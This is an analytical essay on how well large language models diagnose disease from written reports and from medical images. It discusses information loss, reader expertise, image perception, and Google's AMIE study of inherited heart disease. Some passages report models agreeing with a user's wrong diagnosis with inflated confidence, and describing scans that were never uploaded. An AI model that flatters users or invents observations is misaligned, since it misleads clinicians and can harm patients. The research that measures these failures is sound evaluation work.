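Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets a limit on what anyone can learn from a description. Let D be the patient's disease, X the raw data from the test, and T a text that a person writes from X alone. The mutual information I(D;T) measures how much the text reduces uncertainty about the disease, on average. Then

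I(D;T) ≤ I(D;X).

In words, a description of a scan cannot carry more information about the disease than the scan did. The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the scan and the text reveal together:

I(D;X) + I(D;T|X) = I(D;T) + I(D;X|T).

The vertical bar means "given". Since the writer used only the scan, the text adds no information about D for someone who already has the scan, so I(D;T|X) is zero. The last term, I(D;X|T), is how much more someone who has read the text could learn about D from the scan. This term equals the information lost, and it cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The same argument applies when someone turns the report into a summary, and again when someone turns the summary into a prompt.

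Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease and a scan always shows which ones. The scan carries 1 bit of information about whether a patient has the disease, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If the written reports mention the key finding in 90% of the patients who have the disease and in no one else, they carry only about 0.76 bits. Every patient whose report mentions the finding has the disease, but so do 9% (5 in 55) of the patients whose reports don't. A reader can't tell which patients those are without more information about them, however much medicine the reader knows.

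Medical knowledge helps a model use everything the text contains. Findings tend to occur together, so a model can infer from the swinging valve cords that the septum is probably thick, even without the measurement. If reports often omit a finding, the model can also take into account that it may be present but unmentioned. But general knowledge about a disease can't establish what is true of this patient's heart.

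New information about the patient or a second look at the scan can make up for details lost in the written findings. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* tested the effect of adding patient information in 101 patients with liver lesions. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 69 correctly from basic details and the written imaging findings. Adding the patient's complaint or history raised that to 73, and then adding key laboratory results raised it to 77. Radiologists diagnosed 82 correctly. Each addition produced only four more correct diagnoses, a small gain in a sample of this size.

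The inequality assumes that the writer works from the scan alone, which is not always true in research studies. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* used 1,933 published radiology cases, after an LLM filtered out many others that gave the correct diagnosis in the history or the description of the images. A writer who already knows the diagnosis may also emphasize the details that point to it without naming it, which is harder to filter. Published cases can therefore make a model look better than it would on an undiagnosed patient.

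The loss is easier to picture in terms of accuracy. Suppose the deciding finding reaches the text in 90% of cases, and the model is right in 90% of those cases and 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.84, or 84%.

A model that never errs when the finding is present reaches only

0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.93, or 93%.

The original model gives 16 wrong answers per 100 cases, 9 with the finding in the text and 7 without it. Better reasoning can remove the 9, so missing findings will account for a growing share of errors as models improve. Worse reports lower the highest score a model can reach. If the finding reached the text in only 70% of cases, the original model would score 72% and the perfect one 79%. On a benchmark whose cases always include the finding, the original model would score 90% in both settings.

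A model may still do worse with the images than with a description of them, because it may be bad at using the extra detail they contain. In *ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*, GPT-4 got 43% of 106 musculoskeletal cases right from written findings, while GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, got 8% right from the images. Those models are old, but a newer one showed the same pattern. In a 2026 study by Song and colleagues of 93 complex chest cases, covered in Omnicuris' *LLM-augmented diagnostic reasoning in thoracic imaging*, Gemini 3.0 Pro was right 63.9% of the time from readers' descriptions and 52.7% from the images. A person who describes a scan has already picked out what looks abnormal, and this helped these models more than the loss of detail hurt them.

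### How the writer's expertise changes the answer

If a model's accuracy depends heavily on the description, it should matter who writes it. Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested this most cleanly, in a study first released as *The Expertise Paradox*. Four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents without formal radiology training looked at the same 40 difficult brain MRI scans. For each scan, they described the main finding and listed three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then produced their own lists from each description and the patient's clinical details. The scans and models were the same for every group, so differences in the models' accuracy between groups came from the descriptions.

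The table gives the share of lists that included the right diagnosis, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*.

| Who described the scan | Reader's own list | Models' lists from that description |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 78.8–83.8% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 63.2–67.1% |

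The least experienced readers described the scans well enough for the models to find the diagnosis far more often than the readers did themselves. But the models did about 16 percentage points worse with these descriptions than with the neuroradiologists', which expert raters judged the most correct and complete. After the neurology and neurosurgery residents saw GPT-4.1's suggestions, their accuracy rose to 62.6%, still 20 points below neuroradiologists working without help.

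The gap was smaller when all the writers had radiology training. In the chest study, Gemini scored 67.3% with descriptions by thoracic radiologists and 60.4% with descriptions by residents, according to Omnicuris.

Routine hospital reports show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker because each report concerns a different patient. In *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT’s diagnostic performance with radiologists*, Mitsuyama, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 150 MRI reports on brain tumors. Its first choice was right for 80% of the reports by neuroradiologists and 60% of those by general radiologists. Its list of three included the right tumor about equally often, at 95% and 93%. The general radiologists' reports seem to have had enough detail to narrow the diagnosis to a few tumors, but not always enough to identify the right one. Their patients may also have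 been harder to diagnose. All five radiologists who took the same test also scored lower on those reports, although the difference was statistically significant for only one.

In *GPT-4 vs. radiologists* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025), experienced radiologists graded 1,494 chest CT reports against the original scans for clarity, completeness and detail. The reports came from five tertiary hospitals, yet a quarter were of low quality. GPT-4 had to use each report to choose among four types of tumor in the middle of the chest. It was right for 60.8% of the low-quality reports, 73.5% of the medium ones and 80.6% of the high-quality ones. Senior radiologists who read only the reports were right for 51.1% of the low-quality ones and 87.0% of the high-quality ones, and residents for 22.0% and 76.1%. Poor reports lowered the doctors' accuracy more than GPT-4's, perhaps because its broad knowledge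 helped it make more of the few clues left. Some tumors may be hard both to describe and to diagnose, in which case these differences overstate the effect of the writing.

In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), six radiology residents with an average of about six months' experience in brain MRI used a search tool built on GPT-4. Their prompts contained incorrect or inaccurate information in 9.2% of cases. One prompt asked about shrinkage of the whole brain when only the head of the caudate nucleus, a small structure deep inside it, had shrunk. Omissions also made the tool's suggestions less useful. A prompt that left out the bubbly look of a rare tumor produced very unspecific suggestions, and one that left out the age of a patient with an inherited movement disorder produced misleading ones.

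The researchers had marked the abnormality on each scan with an arrow, which gave the residents help that a clinician would not have. Even so, in two cases a resident could not recognize the finding, and the researchers excluded those responses. Someone who has to find the abnormality first would presumably describe the wrong thing more often.

People without medical training have the same problem when they describe symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three models that received the full scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. When participants described the scenarios to the models in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations.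 Participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, worse than the control group, who mostly used web searches or their own knowledge.

The drop from 94.9% to around 70% is roughly how much is lost in the conversation, before anyone decides whether to accept the advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those the participant added more later. The participants had the complete scenario in front of them but left things out because they didn't know which details mattered. A generalist faced with a rare disease can make the same mistake, despite knowing more medicine. The models in this study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are no longer current, and a newer model might ask better follow-up questions.

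### When the prompt contains a theory

Clinicians usually have a diagnosis in mind, so they seldom send a neutral list of findings, and their diagnosis can steer the model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five LLMs for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, on cases involving the mouth, jaw and face. The researchers presented the cases neutrally, with a wrong diagnosis, and with the same wrong diagnosis plus a claim that a specialist had endorsed it.

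The wrong diagnosis lowered every model's accuracy, and the specialist's supposed endorsement lowered it further, to 35.5% across the five models. The odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.92 times as high with the endorsement as with the wrong diagnosis alone. Gemini, the most accurate model on the neutral cases, had one of the largest drops, while DeepSeek's was smaller. The models stated about the same confidence for right and wrong answers. With the endorsement, their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 41.2 percentage points.

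These figures describe the worst case, because the suggested diagnosis was always wrong. A working diagnosis is often right, and mentioning it may then help. But clinicians are most likely to be wrong about diseases they have rarely seen, which is also when they most need an independent opinion. They can partly avoid the problem by asking for the model's view before giving their own, though this works less well if the report they paste in already ends with someone else's conclusion.

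A single word can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues describe a prompt that located a lesion as "juxtacortical", meaning next to the brain's outer layer. The word was accurate enough, but its close association with multiple sclerosis biased the tool toward that disease, when the patient had a rare tumor. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

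### Specialists still have to write the reports

A text-only system loses information and also depends on the people who produce the text. O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge both problems, warning of upstream errors and noting that many kinds of specialists are still needed to report the tests. One person has to interpret the echocardiogram, another the cardiac MRI, and a laboratory has to classify the genetic variants. AMIE's patients had already been referred to a leading center at Stanford. Of the 204 patients, 172 had a resting echocardiogram report, 121 had a cardiac MRI report and 147 had a genetic test report. A patient in a US county without a cardiologist may have none of these reports.

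A distant specialist could report a scan sent from such a county, but this would still take up scarce specialists' time, and someone local would still have to record the scan well. A text-only system is therefore most useful where general cardiologists and radiologists write good reports but nobody has experience with the particular disease, and least useful where even the basic reports are poor or missing.

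In the Munich study, the least experienced readers gained the most from GPT-4.1, 19.4 percentage points compared with 4.4 for the neuroradiologists, but they had brain MRI scans in front of them and could describe what they saw. The results show that a model can help people with limited expertise if the test has been done and someone can put the main finding into words.

O'Sullivan and colleagues defend the use of text by pointing out that electronic consultations already work in much the same way. This is a good reply to the objection that lost information counts against LLMs in particular, because the inequality applies equally to a human reader. If a health system lets a cardiologist advise from a report, it is fair to compare a model with that cardiologist on the same report.

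A written description may not give enough information to answer the question. Even with the electrocardiogram itself, the cardiologists in the Spanish program could resolve fewer than half of the requests from the material they were sent. A specialist who doubts a report can often check the images, but a text-only model can only ask for another description, which it can't check against the originals.

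## Models that read images and tracings directly

A multimodal model takes images or signals as input as well as text. If it is given the echocardiogram itself, it no longer depends on a written description. It would still lack the patient's family history and anything the sonographer didn't record. Its performance also depends on how much of the detail in an image it can use.

### How an image becomes input

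An LLM processes text as short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers. For an image, the software usually cuts the picture into small patches, and a component called a visual encoder turns them into the same kind of lists. The language model then processes the text and image together. *EchoSonar-R* (2026) describes a version for heart ultrasound. One encoder processes each video as a whole, a detector picks out seven heart structures, and another layer converts the results into tokens. The language model receives these tokens with the question and a label for each view, the angle from which the sonographer recorded the video.

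This conversion can make small measurements less accurate. Suppose a program shrinks an ultrasound frame until one millimeter of heart takes up 3 pixels, then cuts it into patches 16 pixels wide. A borderline septum of 13 mm is 39 pixels thick and a diagnostic one of 15 mm is 45, a difference of 6 pixels, or less than half the width of a patch. An encoder can in principle preserve that difference, but much of the usual training consists of matching pictures to captions, which rarely depend on a few pixels.

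Video contains far more data than a still image. An echocardiogram with 80 clips, each two seconds long at 50 frames per second, has 8,000 frames. At 250 tokens per frame, that is 2 million tokens, about as many as in fifteen novels. Systems therefore often skip frames, which can hide motion. If a system keeps one frame per second and the heart beats exactly 60 times a minute, every frame shows the same point in the beat, so the heart appears still. Long signals raise a similar problem. A day of Holter monitoring contains 8,640 ten-second strips, and the abnormal rhythm may appear in only one of them.

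### Scores on scans and tracings

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared radiologists, trainees and five general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. The table shows how often the radiologists, the trainees and GPT-5 diagnosed the cases correctly.

| Type of scan | Radiologists | Trainees | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT (24 cases) | 79% | 57% | 22% |
| MRI (13 cases) | 98% | 58% | 45% |
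| X-ray (13 cases) | 89% | 53% | 31% |

GPT-5 did worse than the trainees on all three. The gap was fewer than two cases on MRI but large on CT. Newer models probably do better. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 52.7% from images in the chest study by Song and colleagues, which is higher than any of GPT-5's scores here, although the cases were different.

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) seem to be harder still. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records from a hospital in Shanghai. The models averaged 17 out of 100 for reading ECG images, and the best scored 20. They averaged 45 for reading heart images, mostly CT scans of the coronary arteries, and 86 for combining written test reports into one summary.

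Combining reports is not only a written task but also an easier one, because it mostly requires a model to copy and order statements correctly. A better comparison is the benchmark's test of whether models recognize an approaching emergency from written observations, which takes medical judgment, as reading an ECG does. The average score on that test was 64, still far above the ECG score.

No doctors took the test, so we can't tell how far the models are from a cardiologist. The benchmark's answer keys are also somewhat doubtful, because the models averaged 17% on five-option ethics questions, where random guessing would get 20%. The ECG result, at least, does not depend much on the scoring method. Li and colleagues scored answers both for specific findings and for overall quality, and the two scores differed by less than two points on ECGs. Older models also did poorly on ECGs. *ECG-R1*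 (2026) reports near-random results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five sets of ECGs, while models built for ECGs did better.

There is less evidence on how well general-purpose models read echocardiograms, and most of it is indirect. *EchoMERIT* (2026) reports that these models perform poorly at combining several views into a measurement unless they have specialized tools. *Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (2026) cites motion as a reason methods for still images don't transfer easily to echocardiograms.

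Training is another problem, even for models built for heart ultrasound. According to *EchoAlign* (2026), developers often pair each video with the report on the whole examination, although one video shows only part of the heart. The model then learns to connect videos with findings they don't show. It may also learn to connect a disease with the scanner's settings or the patient's demographics, and those connections could fail at another hospital.

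### Errors of perception

Models do much better on written cases than on scans, which suggests that misreading the picture, rather than lacking medical knowledge, is a large part of the problem. Tests that require no medicine also suggest this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

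Only 58% of the tasks included an image, so the models gave wrong answers at least about twice as often on tasks with an image as on tasks without one. The shares are approximate because an LLM assigned the causes after reading the failed answers, but a second LLM chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

Longer reasoning did little to fix these errors. Kelly and colleagues grouped the tasks into sets of four close variants and measured the share of sets in which a model solved all four on every attempt. When they raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, that share rose by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones. A model that reasons better about a written case may therefore read a scan hardly any better.

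Models' perception seems to be improving on other visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved only 9 of 85 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions of a drawing, while people solved 96.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model from the same company, solved 90.2% of the visual sets in *Humanity's First Exam* on every attempt. The two tests are too different for a comparison of their scores to measure progress, but the ECG scores in *CardioBench* come from models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and may already be out of date.

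### Correct answers without the image

Even a high score on questions about medical images doesn't prove that a model used the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, without telling the models. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly with images and 45% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy.

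Some of those correct answers are luck, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Others come from clues in the text. A question may mention the patient's age and symptoms, for example, and only one of the diseases listed as answers may fit them. Asadi and colleagues tested how much such clues help by training a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, so beating radiologists on such a benchmark does not show that a model can read X-rays.

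The models rarely pointed out that an image was missing. In more than 60% of cases, across 20 kinds of image, they confidently described pictures that nobody had sent. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it often named urgent diseases, including a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In a clinic, a failed upload could therefore produce a detailed and alarming report instead of an error message.

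Accuracy rose when the researchers supplied the images, so these results don't show that models ignore them. But a single answer doesn't show how much the image contributed, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. A hospital could run the same check before buying a system, and could also swap in another patient's scan. If the answers barely change, the system is mostly relying on the text. The low ECG scores in *CardioBench* are harder to attribute to a flaw in the test, because the models had to write their own interpretations and were given little clinical background to guess from.

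### Multimodal versions of AMIE

Google has built two versions of AMIE that work with more than text. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, enabled AMIE to ask for images during a text chat and interpret them. Actors played patients in 105 scenarios and could upload a skin photo, an ECG or a clinical document such as a laboratory report. Each actor consulted both AMIE and a primary care doctor, and three specialists graded each consultation without knowing which was which.

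AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate overall, and the specialists rated it higher on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled the uploaded material. But when the researchers analyzed each type of scenario separately, AMIE's lead in diagnostic accuracy was statistically significant only for clinical documents, which are mostly text, and not for ECGs or skin photos. Each of these analyses included fewer cases than the overall comparison, so they could have missed a real advantage.

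The weakness on ECGs was clearer in automated tests, where one model played the patient and another graded the answers. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 98% of the cases with documents and 28% of those with ECGs. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The doctors in the human comparison worked in primary care, and a cardiologist would probably read an ECG better than they would.

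The second version of AMIE conducts video calls. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ten primary care doctors and a text-only version in 100 scenarios. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of the video consultations, compared with 77% for the doctors. It also earned 74% of the points for observing and examining the patient, while the doctors earned 47%, partly because they often asked questions instead of having patients perform movements.

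Video improved the examination much more than the diagnosis. The text-only version was about as accurate as the video version, although graders gave it fewer points for perception and examination. It may do worse with real patients than it did with the actors, who had a script and knew what was wrong with them. Ordinary people often leave out the detail that matters, as participants did in the study by Bean and colleagues. The actors also had to imitate physical signs, so the study couldn't test signs that a healthy person can't fake.

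AMIE still did poorly on fast movements. In automated tests on short clips, it scored 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes, and 24% on tremor. The system also relies partly on written descriptions of the video. One component processes the video and keeps a written list of observations. The component that talks to the patient processes only the last five seconds of video and depends on that list for anything earlier, so a sign missed by the first component may never reach the rest of the system.

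Neither study tested AMIE on echocardiograms or cardiac MRI, the main imaging tests for inherited heart disease.

### Systems built for one test

Other AI systems do a single job, such as measuring ejection fraction from an echocardiogram. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) tested one trained on 144,184 ultrasound videos from Stanford. They randomly assigned 3,495 echocardiograms from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles to have the first measurement made by either the AI or a sonographer. A cardiologist then reviewed the full scan, with the left ventricle already outlined, and corrected the outline if necessary. The cardiologists weren't told whether the AI or a sonographer had drawn it, and mostly couldn't tell.

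The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the scans the AI had measured and 27.2% of those a sonographer had measured (95% confidence interval for the difference, 7.7 to 13.2 percentage points). Some corrections could have affected treatment because they crossed 35%, a common threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator. This happened in 1.3% of the AI's scans and 3.1% of the sonographers'.

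This outcome measures how often cardiologists disagreed with a first reading, and that reading may have influenced them. The final values differed from the first ones by an average of 2.79 points in the AI group and 3.77 in the sonographer group. The final values differed much more from those that cardiologists had originally reported for the same scans, by 6.29 and 7.23 points. The AI group's advantage on this more independent comparison was modest. The team excluded 274 scans that were too poor to measure, and the AI had no clear advantage on the remaining poor-quality scans. The scans were old, so the trial could not affect anyone's care.

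*PROTEUS*, a randomized trial at 20 UK centers, did test whether AI improved decisions about patients. The 2,341 participants had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows how the heart responds to exercise or a drug that imitates it. In one group, clinicians also received an AI system's assessment of whether the patient had severe coronary artery disease. Clinicians in both groups then decided whom to send for angiography, an invasive X-ray test of the coronary arteries. A referral counted as correct if the patient had severe disease that needed a procedure to restore blood flow. A decision not to refer counted as a miss if the patient had an acute coronary event within six months.

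The researchers scored these decisions by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.63 with the AI and 0.55 without it. The researchers aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the AUROC with the AI was at most 0.05 lower than without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the AI could have made decisions much worse or much better. The trial therefore did not show that the AI was non-inferior or that it was harmful.

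The main problem was a lack of events. Clinicians referred only 85 patients, of whom 61 had significant disease, and 41 of the patients who weren't referred had an acute coronary event or died. In *PROTEUS*, an account from the company that makes the AI, Upton attributes the lack of events to a referral rate of about 8%, when the planners had expected about 15%. But the published figures, 85 of 2,341 patients, give a rate of less than 4%, and the account doesn't explain the discrepancy.

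*PROTEUS* found signs of a benefit at centers that perform few stress echocardiograms, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a subgroup of an inconclusive trial. A benefit there would fit the Munich finding that less experienced readers gain most from AI. The trial also excluded people with inherited heart muscle disease, so it can't show whether AI would help a general cardiologist recognize these diseases.

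### Three ways to connect a test to a language model

A hospital can give an LLM a written report, the output of a specialized reader, or the images themselves, and errors arise at different steps in each case.

| Arrangement | Where errors enter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a report and an LLM interprets it | The person's measurements, wording and omissions, then the LLM's reasoning | Someone who reopens the scan and can read it |
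| A specialized AI reads the test and an LLM interprets the results | Poor images, unfamiliar scanners and findings the reader cannot report, then the LLM's reasoning | A sonographer or cardiologist who checks the measurements against the images |
| One multimodal model reads the test and gives advice | Perception, reasoning and guesses from the text, all within one answer | Someone who reads the scan independently |

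A specialized model can remove some of the human variation in measurement. In *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, an AI measured 23 features of the heart in 602 echocardiograms and disagreed with each of three human readers less than the readers disagreed with one another. Researchers have begun to connect such models to LLMs. In *EchoMERIT*, the LLM can call specialized models as tools, and *EchoAgent* (2026) describes a system that identifies the views, outlines the structures and measures them before it interprets the results.

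The intermediate results make this arrangement easier to check. In the trial by He and colleagues, a cardiologist could see where the AI had placed the edge of the ventricle and move it. However, many specialized readers can report only a fixed list of findings. If a rare disease isn't on the list, the LLM may receive normal-looking measurements and no sign that anything is missing, whereas a human reader can at least write that something looks odd. This limitation is a serious weakness for subspecialty questions, because developers have the fewest training examples for rare diseases.

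A single multimodal model avoids both the fixed list and the written report, so it could eventually do best. Suppose a specialized reader passes on the deciding finding correctly in 95% of cases, and an LLM then gives the right answer in 90% of those. If a wrong finding always leads to a wrong answer, the pair is right in

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5% of cases.

A multimodal model would have to beat that figure using the images alone. The ECG and radiology results suggest that the general-purpose models of 2025 and early 2026 were far from doing so, though those tests used different tasks and often deliberately hard cases.

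When a model reads images or tracings directly, its errors are also the hardest for a generalist to catch. The model may describe a thickened septum in convincing detail, but *Mirage* shows that it can do the same when no scan was uploaded. A general cardiologist can check the thickness on the echocardiogram, but a family doctor usually can't and would need another reader's report to find the mistake.

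Until multimodal models improve, a hospital could have a person and a specialized AI read each scan separately and send both results to the LLM. If the results disagreed, the clinician would know which measurement to check. The person would need to finish their reading before seeing the AI's, because a cardiologist who sees the AI's number first may adjust their own toward it, and the two readings would then agree even when both are wrong.

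## AMIE on 204 heart cases: the study before the trial

In 2024, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested a version of Google's AMIE built on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model that Google has since replaced with Gemini. The study is still useful because the graders recorded what was wrong with each answer, whether from AMIE or a general cardiologist, as well as which answer they preferred.

### Training by simulated consultation

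Google's researchers first trained AMIE on existing material, including 11,450 medical exam questions and transcripts of 89,027 real conversations between doctors and patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* says the transcripts were not enough because they left out many diseases and because spoken conversation is full of slang, interruptions and unexplained references.

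The researchers therefore had AMIE generate its own consultations. For each disease, it searched the web and wrote a profile of a fictional patient with symptoms, a medical history and a known diagnosis. AMIE then played three roles: the patient, the doctor, and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. It also played a critic with access to the diagnosis, who told the doctor how to improve before the doctor started the consultation again. After two rounds of criticism, the researchers dropped conversations in which the doctor had missed the diagnosis and trained AMIE on the rest. The new version of AMIE then produced the next batch.

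Each batch contained 11,686 conversations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones. Rare diseases therefore made up a much larger share of these conversations than of a doctor's cases, which should help AMIE with inherited heart disease. But every invented patient had a disease, and every conversation had to end with possible diagnoses and a plan for tests or treatment. The conversations did not train AMIE to tell a healthy patient that nothing more was needed. This may be one reason it later recommended too many tests, though O'Sullivan and colleagues did not look for a connection.

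### Nine cases and no further training

O'Sullivan and colleagues adapted AMIE to inherited heart disease using nine Stanford patients whom they kept out of the evaluation. They used five of these patients to choose a prompting method, varying whether AMIE had worked examples, web search or a chance to revise its draft. They also compared giving it the raw test reports with giving it its own summary of them. A specialist cardiologist reviewed the answers and preferred the combination of examples, search and revision.

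The other four patients served as the worked examples, each with an assessment by a specialist cardiologist. "No further training" here means that AMIE's internal parameters stayed the same throughout.

O'Sullivan and colleagues chose the method based on only five cases and one specialist's preference, so one of the rejected combinations may have been better. The examples may also have given AMIE an advantage, because they showed it what a specialist considers a good answer on this form. The researchers do not mention giving the general cardiologists any such examples.

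### From draft to final answer

For each new patient, AMIE used the test reports and the four examples to draft an answer to every question on the form. It then searched the web for relevant guidelines and used what it found to critique and revise its draft.

*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the same steps in more detail for a later version of AMIE built on Gemini. The first prompt asked for all the normal and abnormal findings, then for possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and finally for tests and treatment. AMIE wrote its own search queries after finishing the draft. Its critique had to cover the draft's strengths and weaknesses. This version used no example cases.

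A search can supply facts missing from the model's training, such as the approval of a new drug. However, the draft influences what AMIE searches for. If AMIE mistakes amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, it may look up the wrong guideline and find good support for the wrong treatment. Self-critique has a similar weakness, since a model that missed something in the draft may miss it again when it reviews the draft.

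AMIE did less well in a companion study on breast cancer that used the same procedure. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care*, Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) gave 50 invented cases to AMIE, two internal medicine trainees, two first-year oncology fellows and two experienced general oncologists. Breast cancer specialists judged 76% of AMIE's plans free of harm, compared with 100% of the experienced oncologists' plans and none of the trainees' or fellows' plans.

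Scores of exactly 0 and 100% suggest that the grading was too coarse to measure how large the gaps were. The researchers also used the experienced oncologists' answers as the standard, which may have favored those oncologists. Still, AMIE did worse than experienced generalists in breast cancer, so its cardiology results may not carry over to other specialties.

### The patients, the form and the graders

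The 204 patients were seen consecutively at the Stanford Center for Inherited Cardiovascular Disease. Their ages ranged from 18 to 96, with a median of 59. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy was present in 41, and 40 had left ventricular noncompaction, in which the inner layer of the heart muscle looks spongy. Another 21 had arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy, 16 had dilated cardiomyopathy, and 22 had other genetic conditions. The remaining 64 had coronary disease or other nongenetic problems. Seventy-five patients had tested positive for a genetic variant that causes or probably causes disease.

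Three board-certified general cardiologists from outside Stanford took part. None had dedicated training in cardiovascular genetics or had treated any of the patients. They produced 204 assessments, an average of 68 each.

The cardiologists and AMIE filled in the same form. They recorded an overall impression, whether the patient had a genetic heart disease, and whether to refer the patient to a specialist center. They then gave the most likely diagnosis, a management plan, and any further questions or tests that would help. They saw the genetic results, where these existed, only after completing these answers, and then recorded whether the results changed anything. This order made the first answers a fairer test of how well they could recognize an inherited disease from the heart tests.

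Four Stanford subspecialists graded the answers in random order without knowing who had written them. For each patient, they chose between AMIE's answer and the cardiologist's, or declared a tie, on nine parts of the answer and on the answer as a whole. They also answered five yes/no questions about each answer separately, covering clinically significant errors, unneeded content, omissions, correct reasoning, and inaccuracy for some group of patients. In Google's own account, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan mention two graders instead of four.

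The percentages appear to reflect one verdict per patient, so they don't measure how often two subspecialists would have agreed. AMIE's answers were also longer than the cardiologists', which may have revealed who wrote them. In the eye study, Sevgi and colleagues had AMIE's structured answers rewritten as ordinary prose before the blinded comparison, a precaution that O'Sullivan and colleagues do not report.

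### How AMIE compared with the cardiologists

The table shows how often the graders preferred each answer, with ties making up the rest. The last column gives AMIE's lead in percentage points, with its 90% confidence interval.

| Part of the answer | AMIE | Cardiologist | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 45.1% | 39.7% | 5.4 (−4.9 to 16.2) |
| Overall impression | 39.7% | 32.4% | 7.4 (−2.5 to 17.2) |
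| Whether the disease is genetic | 27.5% | 28.4% | −1.0 (−9.8 to 7.4) |
| Explanation of that judgment | 41.2% | 30.9% | 10.3 (0.5 to 20.1) |
| Whether to refer | 27.5% | 29.4% | −1.9 (−10.3 to 6.9) |
| Diagnosis | 32.3% | 33.3% | −1.0 (−10.3 to 8.3) |
| What else to ask the patient | 49.5% | 29.9% | 19.7 (9.8 to 29.9) |
| What other tests to do | 48.0% | 35.2% | 12.8 (2.5 to 23.0) |
| Management | 47.5% | 34.7% | 12.8 (2.5 to 23.0) |
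| Explanation of genetic results | 38.2% | 28.9% | 9.3 (0.0 to 18.6) |

O'Sullivan and colleagues count AMIE as better in five of the ten domains: the two explanations, the further questions, the further tests and the management plan. It was no better at judging whether the patient had a genetic disease, needed a referral or had a particular diagnosis, so a generalist deciding whether to refer a patient would have gained little from it on average.

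The count of five also depends on a lenient test, the 90% interval. A 95% interval would be about 1.19 times as wide (1.96/1.645). AMIE's lead would then run from about −1.4 to 22.0 points on the first explanation and from about −1.8 to 20.4 on the genetic explanation. Both intervals include zero, so the count would fall to three. O'Sullivan and colleagues report no adjustment for testing ten domains at once, and making one would raise the standard further.

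The paper describes AMIE and the cardiologists as equivalent in the other five domains, but the intervals are too wide to support that. On diagnosis, for example, the data are compatible with anything from a ten-point lead for the cardiologists to an eight-point lead for AMIE. The intervals account for chance differences among patients but not among doctors. With only three cardiologists, one unusually strong or weak doctor could have shifted the results noticeably.

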